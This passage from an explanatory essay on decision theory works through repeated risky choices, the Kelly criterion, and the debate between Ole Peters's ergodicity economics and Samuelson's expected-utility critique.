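| Shifts left, including this one | Continuation value R | Safe | Dangerous | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.35 | dangerous |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.35 | 2.57 | dangerous |
| 3 | 2.57 | 3.57 | 3.66 | dangerous |
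| 4 | 3.66 | 4.66 | 4.64 | safe |
| 10 | 9.66 | 10.66 | 10.04 | safe |

The best plan is to take the safe job for seven shifts and the dangerous job for the last three, which has an expected utility of 10.66. A worker who considers each shift separately takes the dangerous job every time, with a 35% chance of surviving all ten shifts and an expected utility of 8.79. Always choosing the safe job gives a utility of 10.

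This is still ordinary expected utility. The risk cutoff, 1 − V₀ / V₁, already accounts for later opportunities as long as V₀ and V₁ include everything the person could go on to do. People make mistakes when they compare the immediate gain from a risk with only the immediate loss.

Later opportunities can also make a gamble look better, because winning one round lets the player enter the next. Go back to the game of doubling or dying, and suppose utility is 5 + w. Present life is again worth 6 and death 0, but each extra dollar is now as useful as the last. One round is worth 0.51 × 7, or 3.57, so the player refuses it. But a plan to play n rounds is worth

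0.51ⁿ × (5 + 2ⁿ),

which rises above 6 when n reaches 91. The player should therefore agree to 91 rounds in a row, with about a 2 in 10²⁷ chance of surviving them. With the logarithmic scale, every plan is worse than refusing, because the chance of survival falls much faster than the utility of success rises. What makes this player reckless is the assumption that extra money never loses its value, and we can drop that assumption without abandoning expected utility.

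### Growth rates and time averages

Others conclude from games like this one that the average across possible outcomes is the wrong thing to maximise. Their argument begins with bets that risk only money. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake on a favourable bet they can repeat many times. Under the *Kelly criterion*, the gambler stakes the fraction of their wealth that gives the highest average logarithm of wealth, which also makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run.

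For a coin that wins 51% of the time and pays even money, the Kelly fraction is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2% of the gambler's wealth. Staking everything every round would give a higher average wealth after ten rounds, 1.22 times the starting amount instead of 1.004 times, but the gambler would have a 99.88% chance of being broke by then.

The physicist Ole Peters argues that economics should start from what happens to one person over time. Suppose a fair coin doubles a player's wealth on heads and cuts it to 40% on tails. The average outcome rises by 20% a round, so after 20 rounds it is 38 times the starting wealth. But a player who gets ten heads and ten tails keeps only 11% of what they had. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) attributes the difference to two limits, the growth rate as the number of players increases without limit and the growth rate as a single player's number of rounds does. When gains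 and losses multiply, the second limit depends on the logarithm of wealth, without any assumption about how much people enjoy money.

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) turns this into a model of behaviour in which people optimise how their wealth changes over time, which often leads to the same choices as expected utility. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) accepts that the two agree when a person's utility function matches the way their wealth grows. It objects to explaining choices by personality, as if caution about money were only a matter of taste. It also claims that people whose utility functions don't match the dynamics will end up with less wealth.

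The economist Paul Samuelson, a long-standing critic of the Kelly criterion, had challenged this kind of argument in 1971. He accepted that a Kelly gambler who plays for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than someone with a different strategy. But that doesn't make the Kelly gambler better off on average, because the rare outcomes may matter more to some people than the common ones. On the 51% coin, someone with γ = 2 should stake only about 1% of their wealth each time, however long they play, because they mind losses more than a Kelly gambler does. Someone whose utility is proportional to wealth should stake everything each time, again however long they play.

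Later economists have been blunter. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) objects that Peters never defines the economic problem he wants to solve, and interprets his approach as advice to maximise an investment's growth rate. It quotes Peters as crediting Kelly with the idea and calling his own contribution "modest".

Samuelson seems right that a long horizon doesn't determine how much people should mind an unlikely loss. Peters's examples are still a useful warning that a high average can come entirely from outcomes almost nobody will see. Expected utility gives enough weight to the common outcomes only if the utility function levels off as people get richer.

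Neither side's argument about growth settles whether to accept a fatal gamble. A Kelly gambler can stake a small part of their money, such as 2%, but a fatal gamble stakes the player's whole life. To calculate a growth rate for the game of doubling or dying, we also have to decide how much wealth a dead player has. If it is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the player should refuse every risk of death. If we apply the survivors-only rule and leave the dead out, wealth doubles every round and the player should never refuse. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* avoids the problem by considering only situations where money is all that matters.

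To get a sensible answer between these extremes, we need to know how much worse death is than present life. An argument about growth could justify the logarithm in the utility function 6 + ln w, but not the 6. The 6 doesn't have to be accurate for this game, because a person with a logarithmic scale should refuse the first round as long as the constant is above 0.72.
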